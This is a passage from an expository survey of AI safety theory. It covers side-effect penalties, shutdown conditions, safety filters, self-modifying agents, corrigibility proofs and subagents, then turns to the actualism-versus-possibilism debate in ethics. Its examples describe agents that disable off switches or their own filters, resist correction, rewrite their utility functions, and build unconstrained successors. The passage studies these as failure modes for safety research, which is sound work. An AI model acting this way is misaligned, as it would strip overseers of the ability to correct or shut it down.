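When the robot is in a glade, the designer can use a better fallback and have it drive to the dock, then switch off. In a lake, the robot can hold its position for as long as its motors run, or accept damage now and never need them again. Kittel and colleagues call this choice between uninterrupted desirability and eventual safety the lake dilemma. A policy that never lets the robot enter an undesirable state keeps it forever on the ramp, where one power failure could destroy it.

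In some lakes, the robot also cannot stay indefinitely. Before a deadline, it must choose between crossing the water and moving to a backwater, where it can still avoid harm but can no longer reach the dock. This is the "pressing" form of the dilemma. The viability kernel alone is not enough to identify this form, because it contains all the states up to the deadline and in the backwater.

The dilemma arises only if harm can be temporary. If every undesirable state were permanent, like Fallen, no route to a shelter could pass through one, and there would be no lakes. The regions also depend on what the machine does by default. If an engineer fits a brake that closes when the power fails, the whole ramp becomes a shelter, although the robot's available routes have not changed.

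### Doing nothing as a standard of comparison

Researchers also use inaction to measure how much damage an agent does. They want an agent to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room, even if they haven't listed every kind in a failure set. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty β d(s; s′) from the agent's reward, where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the penalty's weight.

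Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options the agent has lost. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already at y, smaller the longer it needs to get there from x, and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is

d(s; s′) = the average over all states y of max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one, which a simple test of whether the agent can undo its actions would miss.

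However, a penalty for losing options can treat safe and unsafe outcomes alike. Suppose the five-state robot can also wait on the Floor, and the baseline is that it waits there forever. Ignoring travel time, it can reach all five states from the Floor. After docking it can reach only Off, and after falling it can reach only Fallen. Docking and falling each remove four of the five states, so both get a penalty of 4/5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a later version could give some states more weight, but the designer would then be specifying the failure set by hand, as with POWER.

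The choice of baseline causes further problems. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the world as the agent had found it, the agent took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi was irreversible. The agent left the diner alone when the baseline was instead the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing from the start.

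In another experiment, the belt carried a vase that would break at the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. With the do-nothing baseline, many versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so leaving it intact counted as a deviation.

A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing the current state only with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action. On its own, it misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it breaks, it would have broken with or without the agent's latest action. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing from both states and compare the two futures.

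*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that the rollouts also handle badly. An agent has to open its front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollouts penalise the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to turn back and close the door.

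| Baseline | Mistake it can cause |
|---|---|
| The starting state | takes the diner's food away |
| Doing nothing from the start | puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Skipping the latest action, with rollouts | leaves the door open |

Comparing with inaction from the start would make the agent close the door, but it would bring back the problem with the rescued vase. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door but keep the effects of the rescue, because the rescue was the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues propose expressing that purpose in the task reward, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact and not just for taking it off the belt.

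Their own method compares the actual state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. It gives the agent extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. The agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that it could also have done the task from the baseline. In a deterministic world, the credit is min{V(s), V(s′)}, where V(s) is the value of the task from the actual state and V(s′) is its value from the baseline. The agent gains nothing by saving the sushi for a future task, since the diner would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

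In small grid worlds, an exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference. A neural-network version interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode on average, compared with 0.64 without the baseline. In the largest puzzle, it caused about one side effect per episode, while an agent with no extra reward caused three.

Krakovna and colleagues stress that the baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe course of action. The difference matters most when safety requires the agent to act. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. A stepwise baseline therefore compares the effects of each action to those of a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Doing nothing would be worse as a fallback, because the car would actually crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but a designer would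 have to define such a baseline separately for each task.

The baseline can also affect whether an agent lets people switch it off. In one test, an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, because they lost no options by staying on compared with being off. Agents penalized for gaining options as well as losing them left the switch alone, but such a penalty also discourages useful changes.

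### Shutting down an agent without harm

An agent that allows shutdown is safe to stop only if shutdown itself does no harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make this one of three conditions. Let U be the value of the outcome to the human, with 0 as a neutral level, and let U_off be its value if the agent shuts down. The conditions are:

1. Obedience: whenever the human asks, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created.
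2. Vigilance: the human asks whenever, given what they know, the expected value of U is below that of U_off.
3. Caution: the expected value of U_off is at least 0.

Together these conditions ensure that the human can expect an outcome no worse than neutral, which has value 0. If letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it, the human asks it to stop and it does. The expected outcome is therefore at least as good as shutdown, and caution keeps the expected value of shutdown at 0 or above. Without caution, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human would have no reason to stop an agent whose shutdown would be a disaster.

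Carey and Everitt calculate the values for vigilance from the agent's actual policy, past and future. Suppose two agents are in the same state and shutting either down is worth 0. One is about to do something worth 5, and the other something worth −10. An overseer who can tell them apart needs to stop only the second, but an overseer who can't expects −2.5 from each and has to stop both. An overseer who always asks for shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything about the agent's future policy, but gets no work out of the agent.

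Like a fallback, caution replaces the agent's future policy with shutdown, but it still depends on what the agent has already done. It also averages the value of shutdown across cases. If shutdown is worth 3 in 80 percent of cases and −10 in the rest, its expected value is 0.4 and the agent counts as cautious, even though switching it off does harm in 20 percent of cases. A designer who wanted the agent to be safe to switch off in every state along the way would need a stricter condition.

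Carey and Everitt note that switching a system off may be dangerous if it is running an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work to other agents. They want shutdown to end the agent's influence on the world and hand control back responsibly. In Heitzig's terms, the network is in a glade if human operators can take over without a blackout, in a lake if they can take over only with a blackout, and in a backwater if nobody else can run it any more.

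In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) examines the proposal to make shutdown an AI system's main goal, with useful work as a secondary goal. The system would run inside two nested software enclosures, with an off switch between them. The inner enclosure would be weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system out. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, visiting a certain website could open the inner enclosure. A system without dangerous abilities could not reach the switch, so it would work on its secondary goal. If it acquired such an ability, it would reach the switch and turn itself off.

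Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held for every dangerous level of ability. First, some lower level must be enough to escape from the inner enclosure. Second, the developers must test a system between the two levels before they build anything stronger. Third, that system must immediately leave the enclosure and press the switch. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger systems. He calls these assumptions "rather strong". Developers might fail to foresee a dangerous ability, or might strengthen the inner enclosure and try again.

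The word "immediately" matters because a system that delayed might first make large changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown would succeed. Conitzer also describes a system that works usefully for years, while people come to depend on it, before it finds a way to switch itself off. Returning to an earlier system might not help if the damage came too quickly, or if a change in the world now allowed the earlier system to shut itself down too. To reduce this risk, he recommends making the ways out of the inner enclosure puzzles that a system solves either at once or never.

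### What remains after the agent is off

Even an immediate and willing shutdown does not stop what the agent has already started. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI system that has to paint a car pink and builds tiny self-copying machines to do it. Pressing the off button stops the system, but the machines may carry on. He calls a plan abortable if people can easily change it to have very little effect on the world. To make this plan abortable, the system would design the machines from the start so that an abort instruction made all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves with little further action by the system.

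Aborting is therefore a different fallback from switching off, and it may need the agent to keep running a little longer. It also limits what the agent may do beforehand. The abort procedure must work from every state the plan passes through, so the agent must not release a machine that cannot receive the abort instruction.

The same problem can arise in the robot's small world. Suppose that at the Edge the robot starts a winch that lowers a heavy crate towards people below, and then goes back to its dock. The robot is in Off, which was safe under every definition so far, while the crate continues to descend. The original description gives this state the same name as the one in which the winch never started. A designer has to split Off in two:

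| State | What happens next | Safe under shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Off, winch stopped | nothing | yes |
| Off, winch running | the crate reaches the people | no |

If the robot can stop the winch only while the robot has power, switching the robot off in the second state removes its last chance to prevent the injury. If the winch has its own stop button, a person could still press it, but this counts towards safety only if the fallback includes that person's actions. "Off" is a safe state only if the state's description includes everything the agent has left running and the fallback deals with it.

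## Agents that can change their own program or constraints

A description that leaves out a running winch makes Off look safer than it is. Leaving out a program the agent can rewrite, or a filter it can switch off, has the same effect. An extended state therefore has three parts, (s, p, c), where s is the state of the world, p is the program the agent runs and c stands for the constraints on it. In ordinary training an outside algorithm changes p, whereas here the agent can change p or c through its own actions.

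With extended states, the policy-relative safe set becomes an ordinary set of states. It includes "on the Floor, running (work, retreat)" but not "on the Floor, running (work, lean)". If p also determines every later change to p and c, and nothing happens by chance, the program acts as a fixed policy, and both kernels again coincide with the policy-relative safe set. In this case the state determines safety, but only because it includes the policy. A designer who doesn't know which program the agent will run next month doesn't know which extended state it will be in either. It is more useful to leave the program open, as before, and add only the constraints to the state.

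### A filter that permits its own removal

Suppose the five-state robot has the filter that replaces leaning with retreating. It also has a new action on the Floor, "disable", which permanently switches the filter off without moving the robot. Each of the five states now has two versions, one with the filter on and one with it off.

Trimming removes both versions of Fallen and Slipping and keeps the other six states. The Floor with the filter off stays in the kernel because a robot there can still dock. "Disable" therefore leads from one state in the kernel to another, so it is viable, and a filter that allows every viable action must allow it. A filter that ignores its own status also allows "Disable", since the robot is on the Floor both before and after.

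If the robot learned (work, lean) while the filter made leaning harmless, it falls three steps after disabling the filter.

The proof that a filter keeps every policy safe holds only if the filter also checks the next action. Once the filter is off, a safe action still exists, but nothing ensures that the robot takes it.

The designer needs a set with a different condition for each of the two versions of a state. With the filter on, only one action needs to lead back into the set, because the filter can choose it, but with the filter off, every action must. Let G be the largest set of non-failure states that meets both conditions.

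| Extended state | In the viability kernel | In G |
|---|---|---|
| Off, filter on | yes | yes |
| Floor, filter on | yes | yes |
| Edge, filter on | yes | yes |
| Off, filter off | yes | yes |
| Floor, filter off | yes | – |
| Edge, filter off | yes | – |

A filter based on G blocks "disable" on the Floor. If the same action were available in Off, the filter could allow it there, since a robot that can never leave its dock needs no filter. In general, removing the filter is safe for every policy exactly when the agent ends up in the invariance kernel of the unfiltered system. If the robot can also wake up and leave the dock, that kernel is empty, so the robot cannot safely be allowed to remove the filter in any state.

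### Replacing a filter

A simpler repair is to add every state with the filter off to the failure set. Trimming then deletes "disable", and the kernel contains Off, Floor and Edge with the filter on. But the designer has to decide what "off" means. If it means only that no filter is running, the robot can install one that blocks nothing. If it means any change to the original filter, the robot can never install a better one, even if the Edge becomes slippery and the robot needs a filter that also blocks working.

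The designer can avoid both problems by judging a filter by its effects. The state then records which filter is installed, and a state belongs to the safe set only if every action the installed filter allows leads to a state in the set. This also rules out indirect removal, such as installing a filter that works well but allows a later switch to an empty one. Trimming finds this set when the list of possible filters is finite, but an agent that can write its own filters has no such list.

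### Three ways to value a change

A filter is meant to stop an agent from making harmful changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which agents would want to make such changes.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and either the policy or the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can change either one in any way at any time. Real agents can do less, so a proof that the agent will not misuse this freedom also covers them. The utility function gives each step a value from 0 to 1 that depends on events in the world and not on the agent's changes to itself. Everitt and colleagues judge the agent by its original utility function and by what actually happens.

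They compare three ways of calculating the value of an action a. Let h′ be the history after the action, π the current policy, uₜ the current utility function, and πₜ₊₁ and uₜ₊₁ the policy and utility function that the action installs.

Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(a) = E[ uₜ(h′) + γ V(h′, πₜ₊₁) ]

A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function but predicts what its new policy will do.

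Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 each time it works, discounts future rewards by γ = 0.9, runs (work, retreat) and has no filter. It is working on the Floor and can change itself at the same time.

| Change | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Switch to leaning at the Edge | 5.26 | 5.26 | 1 |
| Set utility to 1 whatever happens | 10 | 5.26 | between 1 and 5.26 |

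The realistic value in the last row is uncertain because a robot that gets full utility from everything has no reason to retreat rather than lean.

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, they prove that installing a utility function that is 1 everywhere is always optimal, because this earns the maximum possible value of 1/(1 − γ). In their example, an agent that is supposed to play chess finds a bug in the text interface that lets it rewrite its utility function, and then it no longer needs to win. In the worst case, the agent's only goal would be to survive so that it keeps receiving its new utility, which could make it hard to stop.

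An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, because two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at some moment have the same ignorant value. It may therefore damage itself by accident. It resembles the filter that allowed its own removal, since both depend on good behaviour that the agent's next policy may not produce.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose a suboptimal action after some observation. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than the original. An optimal agent would therefore not adopt it.

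The agent has to both predict its new policy and judge the result by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a hedonistic agent would rewrite its utility function even if it predicted its future actions correctly.

Earlier work by Bill Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Everitt and colleagues wanted a result for all optimal policies, so that "things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right". The invariance kernel differs from the viability kernel in the same way, although the results here cover only optimal policies.

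### What the realistic agent leaves unprotected

The theorem holds only for situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. Suppose the robot's utility function rewards being docked, and the robot starts on the Floor with the policy (dock, retreat). It can switch to (dock, lean) without losing utility, because neither policy takes it from the Floor to the Edge. The switch shrinks its safe set from three states to two. If an operator then drives the robot to the Edge by remote control and hands back control, it leans and falls.

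The theorem also implies that the agent will preserve its original utility function, whether or not that function is a good one. Suppose the robot gets 0.1 for working and 1 for leaning, and its filter replaces leaning with retreating, which earns nothing. With the filter on, working whenever possible is worth 0.53. Disabling the filter, working once and then leaning is worth 0.90, so a realistic robot would disable the filter even though it correctly foresees the fall.

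For the same reason, the robot would resist correction. If an engineer wanted to set the value of leaning to 0, the robot would calculate that the change would lead to less utility as measured by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe similar problems in which an agent that is supposed to learn its utility function from people may change itself so that it stops learning, and one that is supposed to explore may stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers utility in the short run.

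A designer could instead make the utility function penalize every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues advise against this because some changes are useful, such as one that makes the program faster but leaves its behavior essentially the same. As with the replacement filters, it may be hard to write a rule that permits only those changes.

Their results also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. They don't cover an agent that keeps its utility function but tampers with the information it receives, for example by making the chess program report a win.

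### Agents that choose imperfectly

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices lose at most a small amount ε of expected discounted utility. If such an agent cannot modify itself and meets this limit in every situation, it never loses more than ε from any point onwards. If it can modify itself and meets the limit only at the start, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

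min{ ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) }

A loss of δ that begins at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent can therefore adopt a policy that will do great damage later and still be within ε of the best choice now. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss reaches its maximum of 10 after 66 steps. That maximum is everything the agent could have earned. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100, reached after 917 steps.

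These figures are upper limits, so an agent may do better, but Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can come within a factor of γ of the limit. A designer who cared only about discounted utility would not mind, since the total loss measured from the start is still at most ε. But designers often discount the future only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and they still care whether the agent causes a disaster in a year.

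The damage can also be concentrated in rare cases. In an example adapted from theirs, with the same ε and γ = 0.9, a warning light comes on in one run in a thousand. The agent switches to a policy that works perfectly unless the light comes on, and loses everything from then on if it does. The expected loss is 0.009, which is within the limit.

Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. These errors are less dangerous in that the possible losses don't grow over time, because such an agent never adopts a policy that looks worse to it. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step in the utility function reduces utility by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and an error of 0.01 in the predicted probabilities reduces it by at most about 1.65. However, these limits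 depend on the largest error in any situation. A utility function that is correct except that it rates one catastrophe as excellent has an error close to 1, so the limit guarantees nothing.

The model leaves out human correction, which Tětek and colleagues consider a reason to do more research on it. It also assumes a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. An agent that persuades its operator to install an update has changed its own program by acting on its environment, and it is hard to say which of its actions count as self-modification. The designer may therefore have to include the operator in the extended state.

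### Learners that outgrow their data

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system cited in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025), repeatedly edits its own code and tools. Such systems have improved their benchmark scores without having to prove anything about their edits. Wang and colleagues asked whether an agent that modifies itself in this way can still learn reliably from limited data.

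Their learner state, which corresponds to the program in the extended state, has five parts: the learning algorithm, the family of models it can choose from, the architecture, the computing hardware, and the rule for accepting edits. The central quantity is the capacity of the model family, measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number yes or no, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger no.

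If a family of models has finite capacity, then for any source of data, a known number of independent examples is enough to find, with high probability, a model close to the best in the family. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when an agent can modify itself if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each family separately is not enough. A family with one model has a capacity of zero, but an agent that can keep moving from one such family to another without limit might eventually reach any model.

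The models an agent can reach depend on the edits it would accept, and therefore on its policy. The designer has to limit the edits themselves to get a guarantee that holds for every policy. Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. An edit must keep the models inside a fixed collection of limited capacity, and it must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the collection and τ is a margin.

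If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, an edit has to lower the measured error by at least 0.08. The old model's true error may be 0.03 lower than measured and the new model's 0.03 higher, so the true error falls by at least 0.02. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30 and no model in the collection has an error below 0.10, the rule can accept at most ten edits. The designer has to fix the collection before looking at the validation data, since otherwise the agent could fit its edits to that data.

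An early version of the paper included a small simulation in which a learner kept extending a polynomial model, with 150 noisy training examples. Its test error was 0.350 with the two gates (a capacity limit and a validation test) and 0.409 without them. According to the paper's appendix, the learner without the gates accepted any extension that did not increase its training error. Because it lacked both gates, the comparison does not show which one helped.

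Edits can also destroy an agent's ability to learn by reducing its memory. Suppose an agent moves to hardware with a fixed number of memory states and has to learn the threshold k in the rule above, where k can be any whole number. Some sets of examples with different correct thresholds will leave it in the same memory state, so it must get the threshold wrong for at least one of those sets. More examples don't help, even though the family's capacity is only 1.

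Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often work far better than such guarantees predict. Their result identifies only when a guarantee is available for every source of data. It also concerns prediction errors rather than harm, since a robot can predict perfectly that leaning will make it fall and still lean.

The two gates have the same weakness as the robot's filter. Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if either the agent cannot change the rule that accepts edits or every permitted change to that rule preserves the capacity limit.

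### Staying correctable

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a position paper that builds on this result, proposes a different kind of safe state. It defines an agent as teachable if the agent can still take in new information from people, including corrections and new goals, after any sequence of permitted self-modifications. The definition is structured much like the discriminating kernel, in that for every sequence of permitted edits the agent could make, some correction must still work.

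An agent can pass every behavioural test and still not be teachable. In one example, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give less weight to the corrections. If each edit halved that weight, ten edits would reduce a correction to about a thousandth of its original effect, while the agent continued to do its task well. An agent could make these edits without being hostile if it had found that corrections tend to reduce its reward.

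The paper's experiment gives only weak support. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier, one of them well past a set limit on training. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, at 91.7 and 91.5 percent, but the gap between test and training error rose from 0.030 to 0.058 with the longer training. The same small correction then improved accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the version trained for less time and 0.44 in the one trained longer, a difference far smaller than the variation the paper reports for each figure. Neither version edited itself, so the experiment shows at most that long training can make a model slightly harder to correct.

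The proposed tests are more useful than this result. An auditor could give the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure whether its behaviour changes in related cases, or test whether it can unlearn something within a fixed budget. Developers could also reserve part of a model for later corrections and prevent ordinary training from using it. Wang and colleagues concede that this may reduce performance, and compare the reserved part to the distance a driver keeps for braking.

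They also consider the objection that hard limits on an agent's actions are safer than teachability. They agree that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but argue that an agent can obey them while becoming harder to correct when the rules have to change. Their own proposal also depends on a hard limit, because the check on self-modification has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as separate hardware or an outside approver.

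### What a designer can verify

An outside approver would have to decide whether a proposed program is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), prove that no algorithm can do this for every program. For any harmless program T and input I, one can build a new program that runs T on I and then harms people. The new program does harm if and only if T finishes. An algorithm that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible, as in the proof for access rights on a computer. They argue that, as a result, no algorithm can contain every program either.

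*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the result covers only arbitrary programs. An approver can accept only programs that come with a proof of safety and reject the rest, so it does not have to classify every program. It will reject some safe programs but will never accept a dangerous one, provided that the proofs rest on a correct model of the world. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, similarly rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. The proof is about utility and not safety, so it has the same limitation as the realistic agent's theorem.

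*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the impossibility result to corrigibility, the property that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. If an attacker may have rewritten the agent in any way, no algorithm can always determine whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi adds that an auditor can use a randomised method to check a limited number of steps efficiently.

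As stated, the second claim seems too strong, because it concerns agents whose probability of a violation within the limit is exactly zero, and random tests cannot distinguish zero from a tiny probability. For example, an agent could guess a solution to a hard logic puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess was right. A fast, exact test of that agent would also reveal whether the puzzle had a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that for all such puzzles. A randomised audit can rule out violations that are reasonably likely within the tested steps, but it will miss an agent that first misbehaves after those steps.

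Nayebi also proposes a restricted design whose safety can be proved in advance. The agent's utility has five components, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights ensure that no gain in the task can make up for a loss in the other four. Nayebi proves that, in a game with a single decision, an optimal agent with these weights always waits for the human's approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

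For longer runs in which the agent makes errors, the guarantee is much weaker. The limit on the chance of a violation is proportional to the size of the errors multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the number of steps. This grows exponentially, like the loss in Tětek and colleagues' theorem. Nayebi's conditions also require a very low γ. The safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most α₄, the weight of that component. It has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is greater than 4α₄, which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.1, the multiplier is already about 1.1 billion after ten steps. The theorem is therefore informative only for very short runs or for agents that make almost no errors.

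### Successors and subagents

An agent can also escape a constraint without changing itself, by creating another agent that doesn't have it. Suppose the five-state robot has an action "build" on the Floor, which puts a second robot there with no filter and a program chosen by the first. The first robot then docks, so its state is Off with the filter on, which passed every test for safety so far. If the second robot runs (work, lean), it falls three steps later. The first robot's filter can't prevent this because it checks only the first robot's actions.

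The extended state therefore has to list every agent that the first one has started, together with its program and constraints. Nayebi's model does this by including in its state a description of each active subagent, which may be its code, network weights or prompt. An agent counts as corrigible only if every subagent it creates, and every subagent those create in turn, is also corrigible.

A designer who knew the second robot's program could check it directly. If the program is unknown, the designer can require the new robot to start in a safe state with the same filter, which then applies this rule to any robot the new one builds. If the robots don't affect one another, the original proof covers all of them. Nayebi similarly has every new agent copy the five utility components exactly. An approver only has to check that the copy is exact, which is much easier than predicting what an arbitrary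 program will do.

An exact copy of a filter protects only a robot with the same abilities as the first, because the viable actions depend on those abilities. The robots may also get in each other's way. If the Edge has room for only one robot to turn round, two robots with working filters can both go there and then be unable to retreat. Each filter would have allowed the move because it was computed for a robot on its own. To prevent this, the designer has to compute the kernel for the whole group, and every new robot adds dimensions to the calculation.

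## Judging a choice by what the agent could do later or by what it will do

Everitt and colleagues describe a "realistic" agent, which judges a change to itself by predicting what it will do afterwards. Moral philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether people should judge their own choices this way.

### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known example is in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986), although Holly Smith had published an earlier version in 1978. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and then writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and never write it. The book would then get no review, or a very late one, which is worse than if he had declined.

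Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept. In their view, people ought to take a step if it belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their lives, and he can accept and then write. Actualists say that he ought to decline. They compare what would happen after each choice, and things would turn out better if he declined. Both sides agree that he could write the review but would not. They disagree about which of these facts determines what he ought to do now.

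Possibilists object that actualism lets people off too easily. It excuses Procrastinate from a duty he could easily fulfil, just because he is the kind of person who would neglect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a harsher case. A murderer could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow. However, if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

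Possibilists also argue from logic. If people ought to do A, and cannot do A without doing B, it seems that they ought to do B. Procrastinate ought to accept and write, which he cannot do without accepting, so he ought to accept. In *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism*, Nair (2022) calls this principle inheritance and shows that three leading versions of actualism must reject it.

Jackson and Pargetter accept that consequence. They hold that what Procrastinate ought to do depends on which options he is comparing. Among whole courses of action, the best is to accept and write, so he ought to do that. If he compares only accepting with declining, he ought to decline, because he would not write if he accepted. He cannot do both, yet they also insist that an acceptable ethical theory must leave people able to fulfil all their duties. They reply that he could fulfil all of his by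 accepting and writing, since he would then have had no duty to decline. In one of the versions Nair examines, the two duties never clash, because an act is obligatory only if its outcome is better than that of every alternative, including longer courses of action. Procrastinate then has a duty to accept and write and no duty to decline but, oddly, still no duty to accept.

Actualists also have a strong objection to possibilism, that following it can predictably bring about the worst outcome. In an example from *Probabilism* (2023), a doctor, Stella, can give a patient two injections. Giving both cures him, giving neither leaves him ill, and giving only the first kills him. Stella would not give the second injection if she gave the first. Under possibilism, she ought to give the first injection because she could also give the second, but if she gives the first, the patient will die.

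Possibilists reply that Stella has an unconditional duty to give both injections, but a conditional duty to give neither if she is not going to give the second. The philosopher Fred Feldman adds that good advice can differ from a person's duty. For example, if a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This explains why a friend might tell Stella not to start, but it does not help Stella herself, who must choose between two conflicting duties.

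Possibilism can be lenient towards bad character too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading about ethics, and can give money to charity tomorrow in either case. Giving the money would be equally good after either evening, but he will give it only if he reads tonight. Under possibilism he may play games, since he could still give tomorrow, but under actualism he ought to read.

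### What the agent can secure now

Procrastinate might fail to write the review in two ways. He might sincerely intend to write it but put it off no matter what he had decided. Or he might accept with no intention of writing it, although he would write it if he now decided to. Simple actualism gives the same answer in both cases, because in both he would accept and not write. But it seems wrong to excuse him in the second case, where he only has to change his mind now.

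Securitism, which Douglas Portmore defended in 2011, considers only the courses of action that a person can secure, meaning those that would follow if the person now had certain intentions and attitudes. On this view, the sincere delayer ought to decline because he cannot secure the review, while the insincere one ought to accept and write it because he can.

Portmore also requires the attitudes to be reasonable. Suppose a man can make sure at 2 p.m. that he eats a healthy meal at 6 p.m. only by convincing himself, absurdly, that his life depends on it. The meal does not count as something he can secure, because he has no duty to hold an irrational belief.

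Securitism still excuses the sincere delayer, even though he could write the review when the time came. Its defenders reply that when he answers the invitation, he cannot control whether he will write it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central idea behind securitism is that people should treat the part of their future they cannot secure as they would treat another person's future.

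Cohen and Timmerman raise another problem in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*. Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. If she goes, she will get drunk and ruin it, which is worth −20. If she declines, she can spend the evening on research, worth 15, or on video games, worth 5. Whatever she decides today, she will play games if she stays at home. The best course she can secure today is therefore to decline and play games, so as of today, she ought to play games that evening. But when the evening comes, she can secure the research, so she ought to do that instead. Her duty changes even though she has done everything she ought to do in between.

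This is consistent, since Alice will control more by the evening than she does today, but she cannot use today's answer as a plan. Cohen and Timmerman argue that every version of securitism has this problem, including one that Jacob Ross designed to avoid it.

They prefer a hybrid view in which a moral "ought" sets the standard of right and wrong and a practical "ought" guides choice. Procrastinate is morally obligated to accept and write, as possibilists hold. But what he has most practical reason to do depends on what he can control now, so the sincere delayer should decline, even though declining is morally wrong.

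| View | Would delay whatever he decides now | Would write if he now decided to |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | accept and write | accept and write |
| Simple actualism | decline | decline |
| Securitism | decline | accept and write |
| Hybrid view | obliged to accept and write, but should decline | accept and write |

The hybrid view avoids the main objections to possibilism and actualism, but only by giving the sincere delayer two answers. One is an obligation he should not act on, though it may still measure how far short of the best he falls. Michael McKinsey's older view makes this explicit by ranking obligations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none. If he presses the third, he violates three obligations: to press nothing, failing that to press the first, and failing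 that to press the second. If he presses the second, he violates only the first two.

### The same questions about a robot

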